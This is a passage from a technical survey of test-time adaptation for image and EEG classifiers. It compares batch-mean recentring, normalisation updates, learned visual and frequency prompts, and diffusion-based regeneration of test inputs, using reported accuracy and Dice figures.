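These figures assume that the system has all of a person's trials before it classifies any. Junqueira, Aristimunha and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Euclidean Alignment with Deep Learning for EEG Decoding*, also tested a more realistic version that computes $\bar R$ from the first 24 trials only. Across three neural networks and two datasets, mean accuracy was 70.5% without alignment, 76.1% with alignment on all the trials and 74.8% with alignment on the first 24. Aligning on those 24 trials without their labels improved accuracy more than using the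 labels to retrain the last layer of the unaligned networks, which gave 71.9%.

The experimenters had asked for equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand trials. He and Wu acknowledge that their method ignores changes in class frequency and may make the two classes harder to tell apart for some people.

### How large a shift has to be

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, use a one-dimensional model to work out when subtracting the batch mean helps. Two equally common classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, have inputs

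$$x = \delta + \mu y + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\delta$ is the shift. The frozen classifier answers "positive" when $x>0$, which is the best rule when $\delta=0$. Subtracting the batch mean $\bar x$ from every input has the same effect as moving the threshold to $\bar x$, because $x-\bar x>0$ exactly when $x>\bar x$.

If the adapter leaves the inputs alone, the error rate is

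$$R(\delta)=\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta+\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a shift to the right, the first term covers the negatives that the shift pushes over the threshold, and the second covers the positives that still fall below it.

Recentring removes $\delta$ but adds the error of the estimate, $\bar x-\delta$. This error averages zero and has variance $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/n$ for a batch of $n$ inputs. Near zero, $R(t)$ is approximately $R(0)+c\,t^2$ for some constant $c$. An uncorrected shift therefore costs about $c\,\delta^2$ in extra errors, and recentring costs about $c\,(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/n$ on average. The two are equal at the critical shift

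$$\delta_c \approx \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Jhawar and Wang prove that there is exactly one such crossing for every batch size. Below this critical shift, recentring raises the error rate. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$, the critical shift is about 0.56 for a batch of 16 and 0.28 for a batch of 64. With no shift, recentring raises the error rate from 2.3% to about 4.0% for a batch of 16 and about 2.7% for a batch of 64.

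Most of this harm comes from chance imbalances between the classes. A random batch of 16 rarely has exactly eight positives, and every extra positive raises the batch mean. This imbalance produces the $\mu^2$ term in the formula, which makes up four fifths of the variance in the example. If every batch had equal numbers of each class, the critical shift would fall to about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, or 0.25 for a batch of 16. Laboratory EEG experiments come close to this balance, which may partly explain why 24 trials were enough.

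### The same mean from a different cause

A large batch removes the noise in the estimate, but label shift can also move the mean, as in the batch that was 90% dogs. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=1$ as before, a very large batch can have a mean of 1 because every input has moved by 1. It can also have that mean when no input has moved but 75% of the inputs are positive, since $0.75\times2-0.25\times2=1$.

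| What changed | Mean | Variance | Error, inputs untouched | Error, inputs recentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input moved by 1 | 1 | 5 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Positives rose from 50% to 75% | 1 | 4 | 2.3% | 11.9% |

After the change in frequencies, the classes are still centred at −2 and 2, so the old threshold is still midway between them. Recentring moves it to 1, much closer to the positives. The share of positives misclassified rises from 2.3% to 15.9%, and positives are now three quarters of the data. Fewer negatives are misclassified, but few were to begin with.

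The threshold should really move a little the other way. When positives are more common, a borderline input is more likely to be positive, so the classifier should accept more of them. For a share $\pi$ of positives, the best threshold is

$$t^{*}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

which is about −0.27 here and gives 1.9% error. Jhawar and Wang prove that under pure label shift of any size, recentring on the exact mean is worse than doing nothing. More data doesn't help, because a larger batch only gives a more precise estimate of the misleading mean.

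In this example, one could identify the cause from the variance, which stays at 5 under a translation and falls to 4 under the change in frequencies. Other cases have no such clue, and Jhawar and Wang also prove that no rule can choose reliably between two situations that give it the same evidence.

The same problem affects brain recordings. Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024), in *SPDIM*, analyse a close relative of Euclidean alignment that recentres the covariance matrices themselves. In their model, people differ in how the skull and electrodes mix the brain's signals, and in how often each class occurs. After recentring, the logarithm of a trial's covariance is, up to a rotation that is the same for everyone,

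$$B\,(\mathbf 1_{y}-\pi_j)+\varepsilon ,$$

where $\mathbf 1_y$ marks the trial's class, $B$ holds each class's effect on the signal, and $\pi_j$ holds the class frequencies for person $j$. The differences in mixing have gone. If $\pi_j$ is the same for everyone, it adds a constant that the classifier can learn to allow for. Otherwise, recentring shifts all of a person's trials by an amount that depends on that person's class frequencies.

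Sleep staging, which labels stretches of a night's recording with stages such as deep sleep or dreaming, has this problem because people spend different proportions of the night in each stage. Li and colleagues add one learned correction per person after the recentring, chosen to make the predictions confident and varied. Their method outperformed earlier ones on public sleep and brain–computer interface datasets. *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment* (2026) extends the method to streaming data and reports that standard alignment fails catastrophically on such data when the class frequencies shift.

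### Recentring inside the network

*NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) applies recentring to a network's internal features, subtracting the average feature vector of the target images just before the last layer. The input stays the same, so this isn't input adaptation, but the arithmetic is almost identical and requires no stored source statistics. In a classifier trained for long enough on balanced classes, the features of each class gather around their own average, and in theory these averages are spread evenly around zero. If so, the average target feature is an estimate of the shift.

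Real networks only approximate this, but the correction works fairly well. For heavy Gaussian noise, Murphy and colleagues compared the features of each corrupted image with those of its clean original. Recentring raised their average cosine similarity from −0.44 to 0.49, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. With 512 images per corruption, recentring also raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 55.6% to 59.2%.

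Almost half of that gain came from low contrast, one of the fifteen corruptions, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The average gain was about 2 points on the other fourteen, and 0.7 on the three kinds of noise among them. This is as expected, because subtracting a single vector can only remove the part of a shift that all the images share. Gains on other test sets were also modest, from 59.2% to 60.3% on ImageNet-R and from 45.4% to 47.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 25.7%, while Tent reached 32.1%.

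One of their results seems to conflict with the Gaussian model. Using an average computed from 50 images of a single class, an extreme label shift, still raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than 3 points. But the test didn't measure accuracy on the class that supplied the images, which is the one most at risk.

In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) studied test-time normalisation, the part of Tent that replaces stored means and variances with those of the current batch. Their network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 95.0%. When each batch held only one class, test-time normalisation cut this to about 20%, although the images had not changed.

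They explain this by the geometry of the later layers, where each class forms a tight cluster and the clusters lie in roughly perpendicular directions from the overall centre. The mean of an all-cat batch is the centre of the cat cluster. Subtracting it moves the cats back towards the overall centre, where many cross a decision boundary, but barely moves the dogs along their own direction. This could explain why Murphy and colleagues saw no harm to the classes they tested.

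Vianna and colleagues also trained a network to detect fatty liver disease in ultrasound images from one hospital, where 84% of the images showed the disease. On further images from that hospital with the usual mix of diseased and healthy livers, test-time normalisation barely changed accuracy (82.3% before, 83.1% after). On a batch with only healthy livers, it reduced accuracy from 51.6% to 21.9%. The change in class frequencies was enough to cause this failure, since the hospital was the same.

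They then tested images from another institution, which used a different ultrasound machine and had patients with obesity:

| Livers in the batch | Stored statistics | Batch statistics | Channel-selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% fatty (the usual mix there) | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| 50% fatty | 65.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| All healthy | 34.6% | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| All fatty | 96.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

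Using batch statistics helped with the real difference between the hospitals when the batch contained both kinds of liver, but hurt when the batch contained only one kind.

The last column shows their remedy, which builds on a finding from corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Updating the statistics only in the earlier layers gave much of the benefit and did far less damage when classes were missing, because early layers have not yet separated the classes. For the same reason, matching the brightness of raw pixels should be safer than matching late features. The advantage disappears if the raw statistic identifies the class, as the covariance does in EEG.

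Channel-selective normalisation decides which of the network's channels to update. Before deployment, it feeds the network labelled source images of one class at a time and measures how far each channel's mean and standard deviation move from their stored values:

$$d^2=(\mu_s-\mu_c)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_c)^2 ,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ come from class $c$ alone. The most class-sensitive channels keep their stored statistics, and the rest use the batch's. The share that keep them rises from none in the first normalisation layer to all in the last. The method runs once on the assumption that the classes are equally common, estimates their frequencies from its own predictions, and runs again with sensitivities weighted by those estimates.

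On single-class batches of clean CIFAR-10 images, this reduced the loss in accuracy from 75 points to 8. With balanced classes and the heaviest corruption, where ordinary test-time normalisation works well, it gained 23.1 points, nearly as much as the 25.2 gained by ordinary normalisation.

On the all-fatty batch it still lost 21 points. The unadapted network's 96.6% on that batch somewhat overstates how well it detects fatty livers, because it also classified most healthy livers as fatty. Average accuracy across the all-healthy and all-fatty batches is 65.6% with stored statistics, 47.7% with batch statistics and 69.4% with the channel-selective method.

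## Learning a small correction to the image

Recentring applies a fixed formula, which suits a change in brightness or colour but can't undo blur or speckle. A more flexible correction has adjustable numbers, which a program tunes on the test images. The program passes the corrected image through the frozen classifier, computes a proxy objective, and uses the gradient to change each number slightly in the direction that improves the objective. It then repeats the process. Computing the gradient means working back through the classifier's layers, which doesn't change their weights but normally requires white-box access, although *FOZO* (2026) tunes a prompt with forward passes alone.

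The simplest such correction is the additive visual prompt, a pattern $v$ of pixel values added to the image $x$ to give $x+v$. The pattern can cover the whole image (a patch) or only a frame around its edge. For a 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a full patch has 3,072 adjustable numbers. Earlier researchers used such patterns as "reversal vectors" to repair images that an attacker had altered. Tsai, Mao and Yang tried them on ordinary corruptions in *Convolutional Visual Prompt for Robust Visual Perception* (2023), found that they barely helped, and replaced the unconstrained pattern with a filter.

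### The convolutional visual prompt

A convolution computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its neighbours, using the same small grid of weights (the kernel) at every position. Depending on the weights, it can blur, sharpen or pick out edges. The convolutional visual prompt adds the filtered image to the original:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{conv}(x, k).$$

The kernel $k$ is 3×3 for CIFAR-10 and 3×3 or 5×5 for ImageNet. $\lambda$ sets the strength. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights, or 27 if each colour channel has its own kernel, and both are under 1% of the patch's 3,072.

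The objective is the contrastive loss. To compute it, Tsai and colleagues first train a small extra network, or head, on clean source images. The head takes the classifier's features from just before the last layer and learns to match cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the same image. Someone who has only the classifier therefore can't use the method as published. Corruption raises the loss, which averaged 1.26 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 3.3 on images with the heaviest Gaussian noise. The correction reduced the loss on those noisy images to 2.6.

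Tsai and colleagues adapt in batches of 16 images:

1. Start the kernel from random values or from a standard sharpening filter.
2. Compute the contrastive loss on the uncorrected images.
3. Apply the kernel, compute the loss again, and adjust $k$ and $\lambda$ by gradient descent. Do this one to five times.
4. If the final loss is higher than the loss in step 2, return to the starting kernel.
5. Classify the corrected images.

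The strength $\lambda$ has a lower bound of 0.5 and an upper bound of 1 or 3, depending on the dataset. The upper bound stops the filter from overwhelming the image. But the lower bound means the method can't easily turn the filter off, and step 4 returns to the starting kernel rather than to the untouched image, so even a clean photograph would be filtered.

On CIFAR-10-C, with a classifier called WideResNet18, the average error over all corruptions and severities was:

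| What changes | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.24% |
| Input: free-form patch | 57.94% |
| Input: convolutional prompt | 52.37% |
| Normalisation layers, same loss | 62.65% |
| All weights, same loss | 69.33% |

Tuning all the weights on the same loss made the classifier 11 points worse, probably because 16 images provide very little information for setting so many weights. However, this comparison makes the frozen model look better than it should. In the same paper, replacing the stored normalisation statistics with those of the batch cut the error to 38.51%, and adding the convolutional prompt lowered it only slightly further, to 37.39%.

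The gains on ImageNet's variants were small. With a ResNet-50, the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C fell from 76.87 to 75.34, and pixelation alone accounted for almost half of the improvement. Tent, restarted for every batch, lowered it to 70.45. The image correction reduced error from 63.8% to 63.1% on ImageNet-R and from 75.9% to 75.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. A CLIP model gained between 0.6 and 1.7 points across four test sets.

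### Free parameters and false solutions

The free-form patch can represent far more corrections than a kernel can, so its poor result needs explaining. Tsai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-C experiment with true labels in place of the contrastive loss. The patch then did better than the convolutional prompt, with 42.0% error against 49.6%. A useful patch evidently exists, but the contrastive loss doesn't lead to it. (They scored the same images whose labels they had used, so some of the patch's gain may come from pushing images towards the given answers without repairing anything.)

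The false solution also developed in a test of up to 30 gradient steps on images with mild Gaussian noise. A patch with no limit on its size greatly reduced the contrastive loss without changing accuracy. With the convolutional prompt, the loss fell more gently, and accuracy rose from 39.5% to 51.1% after one step, 56.1% after five and 59.6% after twenty.

Low-rank prompts allow a more gradual comparison because each increase in rank adds only a little freedom. A pattern of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ patterns, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. At rank 3, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 54.86%, between the errors for the patch and the convolutional prompt. As the rank rose to 31, the contrastive loss kept falling, but the learned pattern moved further from the one that would have cancelled the corruption.

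A kernel is much less prone to this because it applies the same weights everywhere, so it can't add a texture to just one corner that makes the copies of an image easy to match. For the same reason, it can repair only changes that affect every neighbourhood alike. Accuracy rose from 71% to 88% on zoom blur and from 58% to 70% on low contrast, both of which a sharpening filter partly reverses. On snow, which covers some parts of a picture and leaves others clear, accuracy barely changed (71.2% to 71.5%). On JPEG compression, it fell from 45.1% to 43.4%.

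Most of the benefit comes from the designers' choice of filter rather than from learning. A random, untuned kernel lowered the average error from 58.24% to 53.77%, about three quarters of the full gain. The untuned sharpening filter alone raised accuracy on zoom blur from 71.1% to 86.8%. The contrastive loss then refined the filter. The designers chose the sharpening filter as the starting point and set the range of $\lambda$ by experiment, so these choices may be partly fitted to the corruptions in the test.

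The correction can apparently raise accuracy without making the images closer to clean ones. Tsai and colleagues measured the distance between the pixel distributions of clean and mildly corrupted images before and after the correction. It shrank for eight of the fifteen corruptions and grew for seven. Pixelation was one of the seven, although accuracy on pixelated images rose from 23.5% to 30.6% over all severities.

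### A trainable network before the classifier

Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, put a small network in front of the classifier:

$$d(x) = \gamma\,[\,\tau x + (1-\tau)\,r_\psi(x)\,] + \beta .$$

Here $r_\psi$ is a short stack of 3×3 convolutions with nonlinear steps between them, $\tau$ mixes its output with the original image, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift each colour channel. Adaptation starts from $\tau=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, so at first the image passes through unchanged.

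Mummadi and colleagues also adapt the classifier that receives the corrected image. They replace its normalisation statistics and, as in Tent, tune the scale and shift of its normalisation layers, except in the last block. Their results therefore show what an input correction adds to a model that is already adapting, not to a frozen one.

They need no extra head, because the objective uses only the class probabilities. Because entropy pulls only weakly on very confident predictions, they replace it with

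$$L = -\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k},$$

whose pull doesn't fade in this way. A second term pushes the running average of the predictions towards equal class frequencies. Without that term, accuracy fell to 0% on some corruptions. With it, the method assumes balanced classes and is exposed to label shift.

They made five passes through each set of corrupted images at the highest severity. On impulse noise, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 2.0% without adaptation, 43.9% with only the classifier adapted, and 64.1% when the network in front of it was adapted too. Adapting the classifier with true labels, apparently without the extra network, reached only 61.3%. Impulse noise sets scattered pixels to extreme values. A small nonlinear network can learn to detect these pixels and fill them in from their neighbours, whereas a single linear filter treats good and bad pixels alike.

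Accuracy did not improve nearly as much on any other corruption. It rose from 51.1% to 55.0% on low-contrast images and from 41.6% to 43.1% on images with Gaussian noise, and the largest drop was 0.11 points. The network made blurred images slightly less similar to their clean originals. The adaptation also lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

### Learned vectors in a vision transformer

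In a vision transformer, a prompt can act on the vectors that represent image patches instead of on the pixels. *VPA* (Sun, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) either adds a learned vector to each patch vector or inserts extra learned vectors alongside the patch vectors. All the learned vectors start at zero. The second version inserts 50 vectors before every other layer, 300 in total, so only the first 50 are part of the network's input.

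With 768 numbers per vector, these prompts have 230,400 adjustable numbers, more than the pixel values in a standard ImageNet input. They still gave useful corrections, and error changed by only half a point when Sun and colleagues used 50% fewer or 50% more vectors. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. An inserted vector can influence the image only through the attention layers, which determine how the vectors draw on one another, and this may restrict it much as a kernel restricts a filter.

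The choice of objective mattered more. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, the unadapted transformer had 49.1% error. Tuning inserted prompts to minimize entropy over batches, with each batch building on the last, lowered it to 46.5%, compared with 47.4% for Tent. The same kind of prompt reached 36.6% when tuned with pseudo-labels from a memory of earlier images, so most of the improvement seems to come from the memory. For each new image, this method finds the 11 most similar stored images, averages their predictions, and tunes the prompt to reproduce that average on a heavily altered copy of the new image. CFA, the best earlier method in the comparison, had 37.6% error.

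Adding vectors worked less well than inserting them. It left the average error at 47.9% and raised the error on snow from 46.3% to 56.1%. It also helped little on single images, where the method tunes the prompt on random crops and then applies it to the whole image. Each added vector is tied to one position, and the content at that position differs between a crop and the whole image.

*OT-VP* (2024) tunes a prompt to bring the target features closer to stored source features. It measures the gap between them with optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. In one example, the accuracy of a model trained on paintings rose from 63.5% to 81.4% on cartoons. This is weak evidence of the usual gain because it comes from a single pair of datasets picked as an illustration.

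### A frequency prompt for each medical image

Medical segmentation, in which a network outlines structures such as polyps, suits small corrections because images from different scanners and clinics differ mostly in overall colour and lighting. Earlier methods often learned one prompt for a whole target dataset, which overlooks differences between its images, as *DDFP* (2025) points out. *Each Test Image Deserves A Specific Prompt* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced VPTTA, which learns a separate prompt for each image.

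The method first applies a Fourier transform, which writes the image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude $A$ (its strength) and a phase $\Phi$ (its position). The prompt $P$ multiplies the amplitudes of the broadest waves and leaves everything else alone:

$$x' = \mathcal F^{-1}\bigl(P \odot A(x),\ \Phi(x)\bigr).$$

The prompt has 75 adjustable numbers for photographs of the retina and 27 for images of polyps. It leaves the phases and the finer waves unchanged, so it can change a picture's overall tone but can hardly move the edge of a polyp. One gradient step on the prompt brings the features' means and standard deviations closer to those stored in the normalisation layers. A single image is enough because a segmentation network computes features at many positions.

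The usual score, Dice, is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. Chen and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and tested on the others. Their prompt raised average Dice from 65.86 to 71.93 on retinal images and from 75.77 to 80.46 on polyps, while Tent lowered the polyp score to 58.43. Chen and colleagues explain that a model tested on shifted images tends to miss a polyp entirely and with high confidence, so minimizing entropy reinforces the mistake. A low-rank version of their prompt with 9,216 numbers reached only 69.01 on the retinal images, which is further evidence for small, structured corrections.

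However, the prompt by itself raised the retinal score only to 66.90. Two additions produced the rest of the gain. The first is a memory of the last 40 images and their prompts. Each new prompt starts from a weighted average of the 16 stored prompts whose images look most similar to the current one, which raises the score to 70.24. The second blends the current image's statistics into the normalisation layers, strongly at first and less later. Five of the six points gained therefore depend on carrying information between images or changing how the network normalises them, rather than on a correction learned from the current image alone.

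Zhou and others went further in that direction. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Single-Stage Barrier*, combined a VPTTA-style prompt with updates to the normalisation layers' weights. The table gives Dice scores for each retinal dataset used as the source:

| Source dataset | Unadapted | VPTTA | Prompt plus weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIM-ONE-r3 | 64.5 | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| REFUGE (training) | 76.1 | 79.4 | 78.9 |
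| ORIGA | 71.2 | 74.5 | 71.2 |
| REFUGE (validation and test) | 52.7 | 56.5 | 71.8 |
| Drishti-GS | 64.9 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| **Average** | **65.9** | **71.9** | **73.2** |

The higher average comes from one source dataset, where the gain was 15 points. On three of the other four, the prompt without weight updates was better. A second round of adaptation on each image lowered the average to 71.0.

The prompt's size can also be adapted. In *Multi-Scale Global-Instance Prompt Tuning for Continual Test-time Adaptation in Medical Image Segmentation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with a single frequency and add a ring of new ones at each step, keeping the earlier values fixed. They stop when the predictions for the image and its recoloured copies no longer get closer to each other. They combine this with three shared prompts of different sizes and report better results than VPTTA on retinal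 and polyp images.

Li and colleagues also drop VPTTA's memory, arguing that an inverse Fourier transform could recover most of a patient's image from it. How much it could recover depends on what the software stores. A few dozen low-frequency amplitudes without phases would reveal little, but the full set of amplitudes would reveal more.

### Tuning in advance

Tuning a prompt on every image is slow. *From Adaptation to Generalization* (2026) compares VPTTA with a module trained beforehand to produce a prompt suited to each image. VPTTA was slightly more accurate on polyps from unseen datasets, but it took about 3,000 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 20 for the module. The segmentation network itself takes 800 milliseconds.

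Other recent work puts the correction inside the network. *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports 67.5% accuracy on the highest severity of ImageNet-C by adjusting a transformer's attention layers during use. The best result of Sun and colleagues corresponds to 63.4%, but the comparison is rough because the underlying models differ. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) trains small add-on modules inside a frozen image encoder before deployment, then leaves them fixed. The modules learn to make the features of corrupted images follow those of cleaner ones. Training doesn't require clean source images, since it can use pairs in which one image is a further-corrupted copy of the other. This avoids tuning at test time, but someone has to anticipate roughly which corruptions will occur.

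## Regenerating the input with a diffusion model

The methods in this section redraw each test image so that it looks more like the source data, then give the new version to the frozen classifier. Most use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Because a generative model has learned what complete pictures look like, it can draw the half of a dog that falling snow has hidden, which a small filter that sharpens blurred photographs can't do.

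### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes a clean image $x$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$. The proportions depend on a noise level $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest, usually $t=1{,}000$, where nothing recognisable remains of the image. The network takes $x_t$ as input and learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$. Removing a little of the predicted noise gives a slightly cleaner image. Repeating this many times, starting from pure noise, produces a new image that resembles the training images.

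Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, start from a test image instead of pure noise. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), works as follows:

1. Add $N$ steps of noise to the test image $x$, using the formula above.
2. Remove one step of noise with a diffusion model trained on source images.
3. Pull the result towards a coarse version of the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone.
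5. Classify both the original and the regenerated image, average the class probabilities, and answer with the top class.

Without step 3, the diffusion model might turn a cat into a different animal. At each noise level, DDA estimates what the finished image will look like:

$$\hat x = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. It then compares this estimate with the test image through a low-pass filter $\phi_D$, which shrinks an image by a factor $D$ and enlarges it again, so that only broad shapes and colours survive. The correction is

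$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} - w\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\bigl\|\phi_D(x)-\phi_D(\hat x)\bigr\|_2 ,$$

where $w$ sets its strength. With the default $D=4$, the shrunken image has one sixteenth as many pixels as the original, so the guidance has little control over fine detail.

DDA needs only class probabilities from the classifier. It also processes each image separately, so image order can't affect its results the way it affects Tent's.

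### Too little noise or too much

Take two images, $x$ and $x'$. Noising each to level $t$ gives two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, and the KL divergence between them is

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\|x-x'\|^2 .$$

The fraction shrinks towards zero as $t$ rises, so enough noise hides any difference between the two images. The method needs this when $x$ is a cat in fog and $x'$ is the same cat in clear air. But the formula depends only on the distance between the images, so it also applies when $x'$ is a dog. The noise level therefore has to be high enough to hide the corruption but low enough to preserve the class.

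Guidance makes it possible to add more noise without losing the object, but it has a similar trade-off. Gao and colleagues varied the filter's scale and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on the regenerated images alone:

| Filter scale $D$ | Shot noise | Elastic distortion | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4% | 22.2% | 9.5% |
| 4 (default) | 48.7% | 32.3% | 12.0% |
| 8 | 40.4% | 41.6% | 19.7% |

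A fine filter works best on speckle, which averages out over even a small block of pixels. Blur and distortion pass through a fine filter, so the guidance puts them back into the regenerated image. No single filter setting suits every corruption, and without labels it is hard to know which one an image needs.

In *Everything to the Synthetic*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran DDA on clean ImageNet photographs to measure how much regeneration reduces accuracy when there is no shift to remove. They estimated that removing a typical shift requires noise at level 500 or higher, out of 1,000. At level 500, the accuracy of Swin-B, a large vision transformer, fell from 83.4% to 61.6%. At level 1,000, where only the guidance connects the new image to the old one, it fell to 38.5%. The regenerated photographs did not look noticeably different from the originals.

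Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to a hidden mismatch between real and synthetic images, not to poor image quality. To address it, they fine-tune the classifier before deployment, using synthetic images passed through the same diffusion model. This raised accuracy at level 500 to 67.6%, recovering 6 of the 21.8 lost points. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from class information that the noise destroyed, although imperfect fine-tuning could also account for some of it.

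### Accuracy on corrupted photographs

Gao and colleagues tested DDA on the highest severity of ImageNet-C and compared it with DiffPure, an earlier method for removing an attacker's changes to an image. DiffPure adds a modest amount of noise to the image, then removes it without guidance.

| Classifier | Original image | Regenerated image | Average of both (DDA) | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
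| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 16.8% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 39.3% | 44.2% | 28.8% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 38.6% | 44.5% | 28.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 42.8% | 49.4% | 32.7% |

DiffPure lowered the accuracy of all five classifiers, while DDA raised it. Almost all of the ResNet-50's gain came from using the regenerated image. The two largest networks were less accurate on the regenerated images than on the corrupted ones. They gained from averaging the predictions for the two versions, which were wrong on different test examples.

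DDA's gains also depend on the type of corruption. ImageNet-C-bar contains ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. On these, DDA raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4%, but lowered Swin-T's from 44.2% to 43.8% and ConvNeXt-T's from 47.2% to 46.3%. It helped the ResNet-50 more on photographs with a watermark, raising accuracy from 47.4% to 58.3%.

DDA took 13.5 seconds per image on a 2018 graphics card. MEMO, which updates the weights using altered copies of the image, took 0.7 seconds and reached 24.7% accuracy with the ResNet-50. A faster sampler reduced DDA's time to 2.4 seconds and its accuracy to 27.0%. When images arrive in large shuffled batches, Tent uses less compute and is more accurate, reaching 37.8% with the same network.

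### Fog, contrast and frost

*Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) tested DDA on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, classifying only the regenerated images. Average error fell from 43.5% to 33.0%, with the largest drops on noisy images. But error rose from 26.0% to 39.1% on foggy images and from 46.7% to 61.2% on low-contrast ones.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell the test images from clean ones, and scored each corruption by how easy this was. Regeneration lowered the score for Gaussian noise from 1.17 to 0.42, so those images had moved much closer to the source. The score barely changed for fog (0.99 to 1.00) and low contrast (1.29 to 1.31).

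Fog is smooth, so it passes through the low-pass filter and the guidance puts it back into the regenerated image. Gao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may also have been trained on images with similar broad changes, in which case it would reproduce fog as part of a natural image. Averaging with the original prediction prevents most of the harm. In a sample of 500 images per corruption, Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *SteeringTTA* that DDA with averaging still lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 18.6% in fog and from 3.0% to 2.8% at low contrast.

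A regenerated image can mislead a classifier. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a frost-covered photograph of a fire salamander as "black and gold garden spider", with the salamander among its top five predictions. DDA strengthened the frost pattern. The classifier then predicted "spider web", and the salamander dropped out of its top 25.

### Guidance from the classifier

DDA's guidance does not use the classifier's predictions. *GDA* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) guides denoising with three other signals. The first is the entropy of the classifier's average prediction over 16 altered copies of the image. The second rewards similarity to a phrase such as "real photo", as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The third keeps each patch of the new image close to the same patch of the original. After denoising, GDA keeps the original if the regenerated image has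 higher entropy.

On the highest severity of ImageNet-C, GDA reached 31.8% with a ResNet-50, two points more than DDA. It also works on drawings and other renditions, where DDA often fails:

| Method | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R, CLIP | Sketch, ResNet-50 | Sketch, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.0% | 72.7% | 23.0% | 50.7% |
| DDA | 42.0% | 70.6% | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| GDA without entropy | 39.4% | 73.4% | 23.9% | 51.2% |
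| GDA | 44.5% | 76.5% | 25.5% | 55.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the entropy term, which also makes error reinforcement possible because it lets the classifier's predictions influence what the diffusion model generates. If the classifier favors "geyser", an image with more steam may have lower entropy, and the final check would accept it. Tsai and colleagues show that the entropy of GDA's images moves towards that of clean images, but this is weak evidence of repair because GDA minimizes entropy directly.

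The gains also depend on each signal's weight. Changing the weight of the style signal alone moved ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R between 38.6% and 44.5%. The published setting scored best on the test set, so a new user without labels might see a smaller improvement. GDA takes 3.5 seconds per image and needs gradients from the classifier.

SteeringTTA, a method by Yu and colleagues, avoids those gradients. It redraws the image four times in parallel, regularly scores the unfinished versions with the classifier, and replaces poor ones with copies of better ones. Early on, versions score well if the classifier's original candidate classes remain likely, and later if the classifier is confident in one of those classes. Average accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 31.1% for DDA, a difference of fewer than 40 images in 7,500.

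They then scored the versions by the true label, which no real system could do, and accuracy still reached only 33.5%. In fog it was 18.2%, below the unadapted classifier's. A better proxy objective would therefore help this method very little, because its main limit is that the diffusion model rarely generates a version worth choosing.

### A faster editor

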